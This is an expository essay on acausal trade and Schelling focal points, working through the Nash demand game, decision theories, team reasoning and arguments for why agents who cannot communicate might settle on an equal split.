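# Acausal trade and focal points: why agents who cannot communicate might settle on an equal split

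## What must two agents agree on if they cannot communicate?

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other, so neither can reward or punish the other afterwards. Each agent does something the other would want because it predicts that the other is reasoning about it in the same way and doing the same. Writers on the subject usually picture the partners as civilisations or very capable AI systems in parts of the universe that no signal could connect. *The Hour I First Believed*, an openly speculative essay, has a typical example. One superintelligence wants to protect sentient beings, and another, in a different universe, wants as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in exchange its partner turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

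The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who reason alike should cooperate even without any contact, because they will reach the same choice. He called this superrationality. Acausal trade extends it to agents with different goals. Each player in the prisoner's dilemma has only one cooperative move, but trading partners usually have many possible deals, so each must decide both whether to deliver its side of a deal and which deal to choose.

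A researcher can work on one of these problems while assuming the other away. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, imagined agents in separate rooms who never meet and may not know whether the others exist. He expressly set aside any negotiation over the gains and counted a deal as fair if it raised both agents' utility by the same amount. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treated the division of gains as a bargaining problem.

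### A trade between two regions

Suppose two agents, A and B, each control a region with 100 units of some resource. Each can divide the units in its own region between its own ends and the other agent's. The value an agent gets from a region is the square root of the number of units devoted to its ends there, and its total value is the sum across both regions. The square root represents diminishing returns, since each additional unit in a region adds less value than the one before.

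Without trade, A holds 100 units at home and none in B's region, which is worth 10. If both agents split their regions down the middle, A holds 50 units in each, worth about 7.1 twice over. A has given up its least useful 50 units at home and received the most useful 50 somewhere else, and so has B. Other splits also work:

| Share of both regions (A / B) | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
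| No trade | 10 | 10 |
| 50 / 50 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 60 / 40 | 15.5 | 12.6 |
| 70 / 30 | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| 75 / 25 | 17.3 | 10 |

Any split that gives each agent between 25 and 75 units in each region is at least as good for both as no trade, because 25 units are worth 5 in each region, for a total of 10, which is what each agent gets without trading. The two agents here are deliberately alike, which makes "half" easy to define, but agents who want different things can disagree about what an equal split is.

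### Whether to deliver

Suppose for now that 50/50 is the only possible deal. If B hands over 50 units, A ends up with 14.1 by doing the same and 17.1 by keeping everything. If B keeps everything, A ends up with 7.1 by handing over 50 units and 10 by keeping everything. A therefore does better by keeping everything whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with no court to enforce the deal and no second round in which to retaliate.

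What A should do depends on the theory of rational choice it follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. A's choice causes nothing in B's region, so A keeps its 100 units. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice is evidence for. If A and B reason alike, their decisions are correlated, meaning that A's decision to deliver is evidence that B delivers too, though neither decision causes the other. In *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), Armstrong argued that causal decision theorists who cannot interact will cooperate with nobody, and that it would be foolish to cooperate with them, but that two evidential reasoners can cooperate if each thinks it likely that they will reach the same decision.

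The two-region case shows how much correlation this takes. Let p be A's probability that B delivers given that A delivers, and q its probability that B delivers given that A does not. Delivering is worth 7.1 + 7.1p to A, and keeping everything is worth 10 + 7.1q, so delivering is better only if p exceeds q by more than about 0.41. If B is an exact copy of A, p is 1 and q is 0, so delivering is clearly better. A causal reasoner treats B's choice as fixed, which makes p and q equal, so it will not deliver however generous the terms are.

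### What the idea takes for granted

A gap of 0.41 is a lot to expect between strangers, and acausal trade remains speculative, supported only by arguments and toy models. Much of the relevant work is on a related idea, evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which agents across a vast universe cooperate because they are similar enough for their decisions to correlate. Treutlein uses "acausal trade" only for agents who simulate one another, which he thinks is probably feasible only for superhuman AI systems. But he sees no principled distinction between the two ideas, and the definition above covers both.

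First, each agent needs some confidence that the other exists. Nguyen and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, think there is strong evidence for a very large universe, and so for very many agents. But an agent that doubts its partner's existence has much less to gain from trade. If A and B would certainly make the same decision, but each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other exists, the best symmetric deal has each hand over 20 units instead of 50. The expected gain over no trade falls from 4.1 to 1.2. If each thinks the chance is 10%, the gain is about 0.05. Treutlein found the same pattern in a more general model with square-root returns, where the gain falls roughly with the square of the probability that each agent assigns to the other's existence. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly.

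The agents must also care about what happens in places they will never see, and each must have some idea of what the other wants. Nguyen and Aldred grant that present-day humans could hardly work out an alien civilisation's exact values, so they rely on broad guesses, such as that agents who think about this sort of cooperation would rather have more resources than fewer. Treutlein also assumes that agents can commit themselves to a compromise and will not revise it as they learn more about their own circumstances. This assumption is convenient because an agent that discovers it is unusually rich or well placed may well want different terms.

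The most disputed assumption is that the agents' choices are correlated. Nguyen and Aldred consider a population of a million agents, each of whom can take $1 for its own values or have $3 shared among everybody's. They assume that one agent's choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.2 percentage points among agents who share its values and by 0.1 points among agents who do not. Cooperating then yields about $30, compared with $21 for taking the dollar. If the 0.1 were 0.06, taking the dollar would yield more. Nobody knows the real figures, and Nguyen and Aldred call the ratio between them highly contested, though Nguyen believes it is large enough to favor cooperating.

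Agents are well placed to agree without communicating when they are near-copies of each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents may often deal with others very similar to themselves, such as agents that run on the same chatbot. But agents with identical goals have nothing to exchange, so acausal trade needs partners who think alike but want different things.

### Which deal to deliver

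Even if all of that holds, A and B still do not have a deal. Both want to trade, and each would accept a 70/30 split in the other's favour rather than go without. Schelling (1980) described ordinary bargaining in much the same terms in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Within some range of outcomes, each party would rather concede than fail to agree, and very often the other party knows it. Either could do better by insisting, but neither has good reason to think that insisting will work.

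People who can talk settle their terms by making offers. A and B must choose their terms separately, and a mismatch leaves them worse off than they could have been, even when both are willing to deliver. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no party can do better without another doing worse. Treutlein shows that a group of cooperators reaches such an outcome only if all of them maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. In the two-region case, A and B both deliver 50/50 if both give the two sets of values equal weight, and 70/30 if both count A's values about one and a half times as heavily as B's. If each agent instead puts that extra weight on its own values, each keeps 70 units at home, hands over 30, and ends up with 13.8 when both could have had 14.1.

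That loss is small because both agents still delivered something. A trader has reason to be stricter, since it gives up its own units only for what it expects in return. If A will trade only at 70/30 in its own favour, and B only at 70/30 in B's, each foresees the other's refusal, so neither trades and both are back at 10. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they make no deal. Here it is 10 for each agent, assuming that an agent without a deal keeps its region for itself. Treutlein warns that the right disagreement point is unclear in general, because agents who never bargain have no moment at which talks break down.

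### The demand game

The Nash demand game is a simple model of this stricter kind of bargaining. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, proposed to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each player chooses independently, and the version he published in 1953 introduced the demand game. Suppose two players must divide 100 units, and each claims a share at the same time. If the claims add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it claimed. If they add up to more, both get nothing, so the disagreement point is 0 for each.

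An agent's claim corresponds to the smallest share for which it will trade. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, interprets face-to-face haggling the same way, because if bargainers lose nothing by delaying until the deadline, only the lowest share a bargainer would finally accept matters about its strategy.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Every pair of claims that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium. If one player claims less, that player gets less. If one player claims more, the total exceeds 100 and that player gets nothing. At 50/50, a player who switches to 49 loses one unit, and a player who switches to 51 loses everything. The same is true at 70/30, even if B resents the split, because B would get 29 by claiming 29 and nothing by claiming 31.

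All these divisions are also efficient, since every unit goes to somebody and one player can gain only at the other's expense. Efficiency rules out claims of 50 and 40, which leave 10 units that either player could have claimed. It also rules out claims of 100 and 100, even though these form an equilibrium in which neither player can gain by changing only their own claim. But efficiency gives the players no way to choose between 50/50 and 70/30. The same argument applies to the two-region trade, although its range is narrower, from 25 to 75, because its disagreement point is worth something.

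B's best claim therefore depends on what B expects A to do. Suppose B thinks that A will claim either 50 or 70. Claiming 30 guarantees B 30. Claiming 50 gets B 50 if A has also claimed 50 and nothing if A has claimed 70, so B should claim 50 only if it thinks the chance that A has done so is above 60%. Meanwhile, A is trying to make the same estimate about B. Crawford concludes that bargaining is essentially a coordination problem, even when both players know everything about the game. In one equilibrium, for example, each player claims 70 with probability 4/7 and 30 otherwise. Both claim 70 and get nothing about a third of the time, and on average 40 of the 100 units go to nobody.

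Schelling's answer was the focal point, or Schelling point, an outcome that stands out, so that each party expects the other to choose it without any message. It applies here because every full division of the 100 units is an equilibrium, so two agents who cannot communicate need something besides the payoffs to coordinate their claims.

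## What makes one outcome stand out to both sides?

Schelling developed his theory with puzzles in which the players want exactly the same thing. In one, people win a prize if they all write down the same positive number without talking. People who simply pick a number tend to choose ones like 3, 7, 13, 100 and 1. When people had to match, they chose 1 more often than any other number. It stands out because it is the smallest positive whole number, whereas people have many favourite numbers and no good way to tell which one a partner will choose.

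Each player looks for a clue that the other will also use, which is different from guessing what the average person would do. Schelling contrasted this search with a newspaper contest that the economist John Maynard Keynes described in 1936, in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick. Those readers forecast one another's taste, then one another's forecasts, and so on. Players in a matching game don't need to forecast taste, so they could all pick the one ugly face in the set if each expected the others to see it as the obvious one to match on.

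Almost anything can serve as a clue, including precedent, symmetry, geometry and what the players know about each other. In Schelling's words, "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". A clue helps more if it is unique. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to choose a meeting place. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones.

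The same thing can happen when the players' interests conflict. Suppose A and B each call heads or tails. Two heads pay A $3 and B $2, two tails pay A $2 and B $3, and a mismatch pays nothing. When Schelling tried this informally, 16 of 22 people in A's position called heads, and so did 15 of 22 in B's position, although matching on heads paid B less than matching on tails. Those 15 chose well, because against the 22 people in A's position, heads earned B $1.45 on average and tails only $0.82. B might have argued for tails if the two could talk, but here B cannot make a counter-offer.

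Schelling concluded that a rational player should accept the smaller share if the clue points to it. He meant this as advice as well as description, because players who follow a theory and ignore such details do worse than people who have never heard of the theory. His argument doesn't favour equality as such, so if the only clue in the demand game pointed to 70/30, B should claim 30.

### Clues in the payoffs and clues in the labels

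*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates payoff clues from label clues. Equality is a payoff clue, and so is efficiency when one outcome gives the players a larger total than the others. A label distinguishes the players or options without changing what anyone gets. Suppose the players in the demand game can claim only 70 or 30. The two possible agreements are mirror images, so the payoffs cannot help them choose. If one player is called King and the other Duke, both may expect King to get the 70.

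Labels, which standard game theory ignores, can draw people away from an equal split. In another of Schelling's problems, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must cover a tax of $25 without discussing it. Each writes down what they will pay, and if the total falls short, each has to pay the full $25. This is equivalent to the demand game with a $25 refund to divide, and the incomes don't affect the payoffs. Most people nevertheless settled on $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most went back to equal shares. He thought the extra details had obscured the signal from the incomes, leaving only the cruder signal of equality.

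The distinction also affects what we can infer from a choice. Someone who claims half may be following a clue, but may also like equality or feel guilty about taking more. Hardly anyone prefers the word "heads" for its own sake, so a choice that follows a label is better evidence of focal-point reasoning. Labels seem to lose their influence easily, though. Isoni and colleagues describe experiments in which a label that helped players with identical interests coordinate well lost most of its effect once their interests diverged slightly.

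### Three theories of how players use clues

Schelling described what players look for but left the reasoning rather loose. Later theorists have tried to make it exact, and a small game shows where they differ. Two players each press one of three buttons. Two of the buttons are worth 10 and the third is worth 9. If both players press the same button, each gets that button's value; otherwise they get nothing. Suppose for now that the players can tell the buttons apart only by their payoffs.

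In level-k reasoning, each player best-responds to a partner who thinks one step less. A level-0 player acts naively, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, and so on. (In cognitive hierarchy theory, a close relative, players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.) A naive player here would probably press one of the 10s. With such a partner, pressing a 10 earns 5 on average and pressing the 9 earns nothing, so players at level 1 and above also press a 10. Two such players match half the time. The outcome is the same if the naive player presses any button at random, because a 10 then earns 3.3 on average and the 9 earns 3. *Focal Points Revisited* (2017) treats best-responding to a random partner as a "less exotic" rival to team reasoning.

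In a level-k account, clues affect choices through the naive, level-0 player. If naive players lean towards a red button, level 1 presses red to match them, and the higher levels follow. In the demand game, the best reply to any claim is to claim the rest. If naive players claim 50, every level claims 50. If they claim 70, level 1 claims 30, level 2 claims 70, and higher levels keep alternating. Two level-1 players then leave 40 units unclaimed, and two level-2 players get nothing. A level-k theorist can therefore explain an equal split only by assuming that naive players already favour one.

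In team reasoning, each person asks "What should we do?" Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, traces the idea to the philosopher David Hodgson and illustrates it with two footballers. One must pass left or right while the other runs left or right, and they cannot confer. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance if they choose differently. Their coach tells them both to go right. A player who asks only "What should I do, given what I expect my teammate to do?" can complain that the coach has given him no reason to go right, since doing so is good for him only if his teammate does the same. The advice makes sense once both players take it as an answer to "What should we do?"

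A team reasoner therefore compares rules that both players could follow, picks the one with the best result, and does their own part in it. For the three buttons, the comparison looks like this:

| Rule that both players follow | Chance of a match | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Press any button | 1 in 3 | 3.2 |
| Press either of the 10s | 1 in 2 | 5 |
| Press the 9 | certain | 9 |

Two team reasoners press the 9, the least valuable button, because it is the only one they can be sure they will both choose. Schelling suggested the same answer for a version with three 10s and one 9. People seem capable of both kinds of reasoning. *Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments, one that strongly supported team reasoning and one that supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

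Team reasoning helps less when the players want different things. In the button game, the best outcome for the pair is obvious, but in the demand game, 50/50 and 70/30 splits both use all 100 units, so neither is obviously better for the pair. In the philosopher David Gauthier's theory, which Sugden regards as a version of team reasoning, each player does their part in the deal the two would have agreed on if they could have bargained. But this only helps if both players know what rational bargainers would agree on, which is what A and B are trying to work out.

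The economist Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory deals with an earlier step, how the players see their options. A player can choose only among options that their own description of the game distinguishes. Sugden gives the example of two players who must mark the same shape in a picture of one circle and nine triangles. A player whose description doesn't distinguish one triangle from another cannot decide on a particular triangle. They can only pick any shape at random, pick any triangle at random, or choose the circle. If both players do the same, they have a 1 in 10 chance of matching in the first case and a 1 in 9 chance in the second, and they are certain to match in the third.

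The table for the three buttons already depends on a description of this kind, since it treats the two 10s as interchangeable. Suppose one of them is red. If both players notice, "press the red 10" guarantees each of them 10, and the 9 is no longer the best choice. If only A notices, B will still press the 9, and A gets nothing by pressing red. A player who sees a clue therefore also has to judge whether the other has seen it. Assuming that B will press red if B has noticed the colour, A should press red only if A thinks the chance that B has noticed is above about 47%.

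Describing the options the same way doesn't guarantee that both players will choose the 9 either. Two players who lump the 10s together still face a choice between "a 10", which is worth 5 on average if both choose it, and "the 9", which is worth 9. This has the same structure as the footballers' problem. If each is sure that the other will press a 10, each does best to press a 10 too. Bacharach also needs something like team reasoning to explain why both would choose the 9.

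### Does a clue give anyone a reason to follow it?

In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert doubted that a clue could influence a perfectly rational player's choice. She imagined two strangers whose kidnapper has locked them in separate cells, each with a board of red, blue, yellow and purple buttons. They go free if they press the same colour and die if they don't. Both hear a radio report about the president's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and even the food are red. Red then stands out to both of them, and both know that it does.

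Sally should press red if Joe will, so she tries to work out what he will do. Joe is in the same position and is trying to predict her choice, so however far she follows his reasoning, it leads back to what she will do. Assigning probabilities doesn't help, because she would need a reason to think he is more likely to press red than blue. Knowing that people usually choose whatever stands out would give her one, but that is a fact about people's habits, and Gilbert was asking what follows from rationality and salience alone.

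In another version, the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will never press it. Red now stands out even more, but only because neither of them will choose it. Gilbert took this to show that standing out is not in itself a reason to choose something. She also rejected the philosopher Jane Heal's argument that the salient option is worth choosing because it is the only way, or the most reliable way, to coordinate. Any other colour would free Sally and Joe just as well if they both pressed it.

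Gilbert didn't deny that people use clues successfully. She suspected that they feel an instinctive pull towards whatever stands out and, knowing that others feel it too, see no reason to resist. The philosopher David Lewis had pointed out that it would be enough for people to believe that others feel this pull. If Sally thinks Joe will press red as a last resort, she has a good reason to press red too. Joe may be thinking the same about her, so they may both choose red for a reason while believing that the other is acting on impulse.

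Gauthier had tried to do without any such belief by changing how the players describe their choice. In his example, one person is travelling to London on one of two trains, which arrive at the same time at different stations, and a friend must decide which station to go to. Neither prefers one station, but the Midland line stands out because it carries more passengers. Gauthier let each player either seek the salient option or ignore salience and pick a station at random. If meeting is worth 5 to each player, each gets 5 when both seek the salient option and 2.5 on average otherwise, so seeking is never the worse choice. Gilbert replied that each player has reason to think in these terms only if the other will. If the players also consider deliberately going to the quieter station, they would be sure to meet if both did that too, so they face the original problem again. Gauthier has to assume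 that both players leave that option out.

A defender of team reasoning can grant that Sally has no reason to press red if she asks only what is best given Joe's choice. On this view, she should instead ask which rule would free them both, and then follow it. This assumes that Joe reasons as a member of the same team and that they both arrive at the same rule, though "press blue" would free them just as surely as "press the colour from the radio". Frame theory can fill that gap if both players see blue, yellow and purple simply as colours the radio didn't mention, because red is then the only colour they can single out. But the other colours have names too, so each player must also assume that the other is ignoring those names.

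Sugden sides with Schelling and reads his defence as practical. Following clues is good advice for each person because other people do follow them, it becomes better advice as more people take it, and everyone gains if everyone does. Gilbert could accept nearly all of this, because it starts from a known human tendency to follow clues. Her argument seems right about agents who know only that the others are rational, and each reply to it succeeds by giving those agents a further shared expectation. Agents whose decisions are correlated would still need such an expectation. If Sally and Joe reason so alike that her pressing red is evidence that he presses red, then her pressing blue is equally good evidence that he presses blue.

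### Which clues would work between strangers?

Unlike Sally and Joe, who heard the same broadcast, agents with no shared history cannot rely on heads coming before tails, or on a busy railway line. Even people from the same country may differ in what they can notice. Schelling observed that ordinary people lost on a circular plain might naturally head for its centre. If the area were irregular, only a mathematician would think of going to its centre of gravity, and waiting there would make sense only if the mathematician expected to meet another.

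The most promising clues for strangers are ones that both must know. In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison asked which radio frequency astronomers should search for signals from other civilisations. They proposed 1,420 megahertz, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits radio waves, because every observer in the universe must know it. Schelling recognised this as the kind of matching game he had studied. Both sides can very likely perceive this clue, but the other civilisation must also think of using it as a meeting point and expect its unknown listeners to do the same.

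Two agents who hope to trade already need some idea of what the other stands to gain. Clues in the payoffs should therefore be easier for both to recognize than clues in labels, which is one reason to take an equal split seriously as a focal point for strangers. But they may still interpret the same payoffs differently. Schelling noted that Nash and the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite had worked out conflicting mathematical solutions to the bargaining problem. He thought this implied that even mathematicians may not share enough of an aesthetic to converge on one answer.

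## Why half rather than some other share?

Two strangers could both recognise an equal split as a clue, but 70/30 is also an equilibrium of the demand game, just as 50/50 is. An argument for half therefore has to add an assumption to the rules of the game. There are four main arguments of this kind, and some of their assumptions are much easier to accept than others.

### The largest claim both can make

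Suppose A and B must make the same claim. If both claim 40, each gets 40 and 20 of the 100 units go unclaimed. If both claim 60, both get nothing. The most they can both claim and still receive is 50, because the two claims then add up to exactly 100.

The players couldn't do better by randomising. If each draws a claim from the same list with the same odds, both receive the same amount on average. They never receive more than 100 between them, so neither can expect more than 50.

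The weak point of this argument is the requirement that the claims match. Agents who reason alike have some ground for accepting it, which is the idea behind Hofstadter's superrationality, but they can still make different claims. For example, both could follow the rule "whoever has more resources claims 70 and the other claims 30". The argument needs some reason to exclude rules of that kind.

### Who would get the 70?

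A rule for a 70/30 split has to tell each player which share is theirs. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008), in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, imagine each player hiring a game theorist to advise them on a game nobody has played before. Each theorist writes the game down as a table and calls their own client player 1. If the advice is "player 1 claims 70", both clients claim 70 and get nothing.

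A consultant's advice must be an equilibrium, give equal probability to options that nothing distinguishes, and treat players alike if nothing distinguishes them. Players can be distinguished by their labels as well as their payoffs, so if they had titles such as King and Duke, the consultant could advise them differently.

These conditions can leave a consultant with little advice to give. In one example, four players sit around a table with four identical objects, and each wins $12 if they all choose the same one. Recommending "object A" doesn't help, because another consultant may have given that name to a different object. The consultant can only advise choosing at random, in which case all four players match one time in 64. If one object looks different from the other three, the consultant can recommend choosing the odd one out, even if nobody has seen such an object before.

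The demand game raises the same difficulty if the players can claim only 70 or 30 and have no titles. If both are told to claim 70, they get nothing. Both claiming 30 isn't an equilibrium, because either player would do better by switching to 70. That leaves only a random mixture of the two claims, which is worth 30 to each. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics similarly conclude that only a mixed equilibrium survives in the Battle of the Sexes, a game with the same structure as Schelling's heads-or-tails puzzle, when the players have no shared way to say who is player 1.

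If the players can also claim 50, the consultants can make a much better recommendation, "Claim 50". It means the same thing to both clients, is an equilibrium, and gives each of them 50.

People who play a game repeatedly can create the labels they lack. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Haller and Crawford (1990) studied players with identical preferences who repeatedly face the same coordination game and are unsure how their partners will respond. In some of their examples, players use precedents as focal points. Once two players have matched by luck, they can return to "the option we both chose last time". But Goyal and Janssen objected that this also requires a convention. With two options, both players could repeat their choices after a lucky match or both could switch, and either rule would keep them matched. Besides, A and B have no earlier round in which to match by luck, and no population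 whose habits could settle the matter over time.

Acausal traders have some labels, because they already need a rough idea of each other's goals. Both could follow a rule such as "the paperclip maker gets 70", but they could equally well follow the opposite rule. Age, size and wealth each supply another pair of opposite rules, so ten known differences yield twenty rules for a 70/30 split. To use one of them, the agents must settle on the same difference and the same direction. "Half each" has no opposite, because it stays the same when the agents swap places.

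Half remains available when there are extra labels. In the framework of Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, more information adds to the list of acceptable recommendations and removes none. An agent that doesn't know which labels its partner can see can still claim half, though the partner may have adopted one of the other rules.

### Symmetric ways to fail

Treating the players alike does not by itself lead to half. It is also an equilibrium for both players to claim 100, and that treats them alike too. *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) summarises work by Malueg and by Connell and Rasmusen, who found many more equilibria in which both players randomise in the same way. Both may randomise between claims of 30 and 70, among claims of 30, 40, 60 and 70, or over the whole interval from 30 to 70.

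The odds follow from the rule that players will randomise only between claims that earn them the same amount. With four claims, each player chooses 30 with probability 3/7, 40 with probability 1/14, and 60 and 70 with probability 1/4 each. Some of these equilibria are much worse than others:

| What each player claims | Average payoff to each | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | none |
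| 49 or 51 | 49 | 0.2% |
| 30, 40, 60 or 70 | 30 | 29% |
| 30 or 70 | 30 | 33% |
| 1 or 99 | 1 | 98% |
| 100 | 0 | certain |

In each of the mixtures, the average payoff equals the lowest claim. A player who makes the lowest claim always receives it, because the highest claim leaves exactly that amount. Every other claim in the mixture must have the same average payoff. Since the lowest claim is below 50, both players do worse with these mixtures than if both claimed half.

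Symmetry therefore has to be combined with efficiency. Rasmusen notes that the two together are enough to single out 50/50 when the players value shares in the same way. Symmetry also aligns the players' preferences. A and B disagree about whether 70/30 is better than 30/70, but if they consider only rules that treat them alike, both prefer a certain 50 to everything else in the table. Like the players with the three buttons, they then want the same outcome and only have to find it.

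They still need a shared principle of looking for the best outcome. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics call such a principle a meta-norm. Players bring it to the game, because the three conditions on advice are not enough to produce it. *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games* (Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers, 2012) uses efficiency and simplicity to pick out focal strategies in repeated games, and its experiments supported many aspects of the theory. Efficiency is an easy principle to attribute to a stranger, since both parties gain from following it. But expecting the other agent to follow it is still an expectation of the sort that Gilbert thought rationality alone could not supply.

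### If the other might claim anything

A could also treat every claim by B from 0 to 100 as equally likely. If A claims x, the two claims then fit within 100 with probability (100 − x)/100, so A gets x(100 − x)/100 on average. Claiming 50 yields an average of 25, claiming 30 or 70 yields 21, and claiming 90 yields only 9. The best claim is therefore 50, and A can reach it without assuming that B is rational, thinks as A does or shares any labels with A.

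But if B reasons the same way, B will certainly claim 50, so A was wrong to think that B might claim any amount. Rasmusen makes this objection to a 1979 model by Alvin Roth, in which each bargainer chooses the best share given a belief about the other's proposal. The two beliefs in that model are inconsistent with each other. In the demand game, the mistake doesn't change A's best claim, because 50 is also the best reply to a partner who claims 50.

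Level-k reasoning can lead players to claim half even if naive players don't favour it. If naive players claim at random from the whole range, level-1 players will claim 50, and so will players at every higher level.

The result depends heavily on the range, though. Suppose A thinks that B is reasonable and equally likely to claim anything from 30 to 70. This range is centered on half, but A's best claim is 35, which earns 30.6 on average, compared with 25 for a claim of 50. Two agents who think like this leave 30 units unclaimed. The argument also assumes that 100 units are worth twice as much as 50. If an agent's payoff is the square root of its share, as in the two-region trade, and it gets nothing without a deal, it should claim only a third when the other is equally likely to claim any amount.

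It is also unclear which quantity an ignorant agent should treat as evenly spread. Suppose A cares about units, but thinks the square root of B's claim is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. That belief makes low claims by B more likely, so A should claim about 67. If B does the same, both get nothing. A knows nothing about B, so it has no basis for choosing between these beliefs, which makes this the least secure of the four arguments.

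### Nash's smoothed game

In 1953 Nash replaced the demand game's sharp cutoff at 100 with a gradual one. In a simple version of his smoothed game, claims of x and y succeed with probability h(x + y), which falls as the total rises. This would make sense if, for example, the players weren't sure how many units they had to divide. Nash then considered what happens as h falls more steeply and the smoothed game approaches the original.

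A expects to receive x·h(x + y). Raising its claim slightly gives A a little more if the claims succeed, but makes success less likely. At A's best claim these effects cancel out, so h + xh′ = 0, where h′ (which is negative) is the rate at which the chance of success changes as the total rises. The same reasoning for B gives h + yh′ = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves (x − y)h′ = 0. If the claims have any chance of success, h′ cannot be zero, so x = y.

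The player with the larger claim has more to lose if the deal fails. In a 70/30 split of 100 units, a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of success lowers the expected payoff of the player claiming 70 by 0.7 units and that of the other player by 0.3. So if the player claiming 70 is content with that claim, the other still has reason to ask for more than 30.

For example, suppose the chance that both claims succeed is h = 1/(1 + e^(s − 100)), where s is their total. That chance is 98% at a total of 96, 50% at 100 and 2% at 104. In equilibrium each player claims about 48.1, and the claims succeed about 98% of the time. With a steeper curve, the claims move closer to 50.

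However, the pull towards half is weak. If A claims 68 and B claims 28, B's best response is to raise its claim to about 28.7, which increases its average payoff from 27.5 to 27.7. A player who reasons only roughly might not bother. Steeper curves make the incentive even smaller, since 70/30 is an exact equilibrium when the edge is sharp.

The shape of the curve matters as well. Suppose claims are certain to succeed if they total 95 or less, and the chance of success then falls in a straight line to zero at 105. Any division of 95 that gives each player at least 10 is an equilibrium, including 70/25. Nobody gains by claiming less, because success is already certain, and nobody gains by claiming more, because the lower chance of success outweighs the larger claim. The corner at 95 therefore leaves many equilibria, which the smoothing was supposed to remove.

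A more serious difficulty is that both players use the same h, and so are equally uncertain about the total. This is a strong assumption for agents who have to estimate each other's resources from afar. Suppose A's beliefs follow the curve above, but B is less certain and has a curve twice as spread out (1/(1 + e^((s − 100)/2))). If each knows the other's curve, A claims about 76 in equilibrium and B only about 19. A then thinks the claims are 99% likely to succeed, while B puts the chance at 90% and is reluctant to claim more. Even if both were ten times more certain, A would claim about 93 and B about 6.

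Rasmusen builds a simpler model on the same idea. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but raises the risk that bargaining breaks down. In his first example, a player's share is their fraction of the total toughness, and the chance of a breakdown is the total divided by 12. The only equilibrium is for both to choose a toughness of 3, so they split the gains equally if they reach a deal, but bargaining breaks down half the time. In other versions, breakdowns can be arbitrarily rare. The model again assumes equal treatment, because swapping the players' levels of toughness swaps their shares and leaves the risk unchanged. When Rasmusen makes one player more averse to risk, that player gets less than half.

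### Is an unequal split irrational?

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash assumed symmetry as an axiom of his bargaining solution. The economist John Harsanyi, who built on Nash's theory, gave a reason for it in 1956. If two bargainers are in the same position, neither will offer better terms than the other would offer in return, so they will share the gain equally. Harsanyi later called symmetry the fundamental postulate of the theory and based it on what one rational bargainer can expect from another.

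Schelling rejected this in an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*. He was willing to work with Harsanyi's claim that rational players can both recognise some outcome as the solution. But Harsanyi also claimed that symmetry determines which outcome it is, and Schelling denied that this follows from the players being rational.

He imagined two people who can divide $100 if they agree how, and who readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. They value money in the same way, and both know it. B expects A to demand $80, A expects B to accept $20, and each knows what the other expects. These expectations are correct, so it is hard to say what mistake B has made. Perhaps they both saw "A $80, B $20" on a blackboard, or read that two other players divided their money that way. If B had held out for $50, B would have misjudged the situation. An observer can call the agreement irrational only by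 making symmetry part of the definition of rationality, which is the point in dispute.

A defender of symmetry could reply that two people could hardly arrive at 80/20 separately except by luck, since there are 9,999 ways to divide $100 to the nearest cent that leave both players with something. Schelling agreed that the players need a clue, and thought that this explains the appeal of symmetry. Only one of the 9,999 divisions is equal, so equality picks out a single outcome. But other clues, such as a number on a blackboard, can do this too, and Schelling wrote that the appeal of symmetry then "is no longer mathematical, it is introspective".

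Which clue will prevail is then an empirical question. Crawford's *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction* opens with Schelling's remark that one cannot deduce what understandings players will reach without evidence, any more than one can prove that a joke is funny.

Schelling took a similar view of Nash's smoothing. Treating the sharp-edged game as the limit of smoother ones lets players single out one equilibrium, and they may well do this if they have nothing better, but logic doesn't oblige them to. The examples above support him, since different ways of smoothing the same game can lead to an equal split, to a range of divisions, or to 93 and 6.

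Suppose that A and B are partners who win the same prize if the numbers they each write down add up to exactly 100. They don't care how the 100 is divided, but each would probably write 50. Schelling described a similar game in which partners would choose Nash's solution instead of half. He suggested that theorists may have the explanation backwards, and conjectured that the solution seems right in bargaining because it would be so useful to partners who only wanted to match. If everyone can see that partners would use it, a bargainer has little hope that expectations will settle anywhere else.

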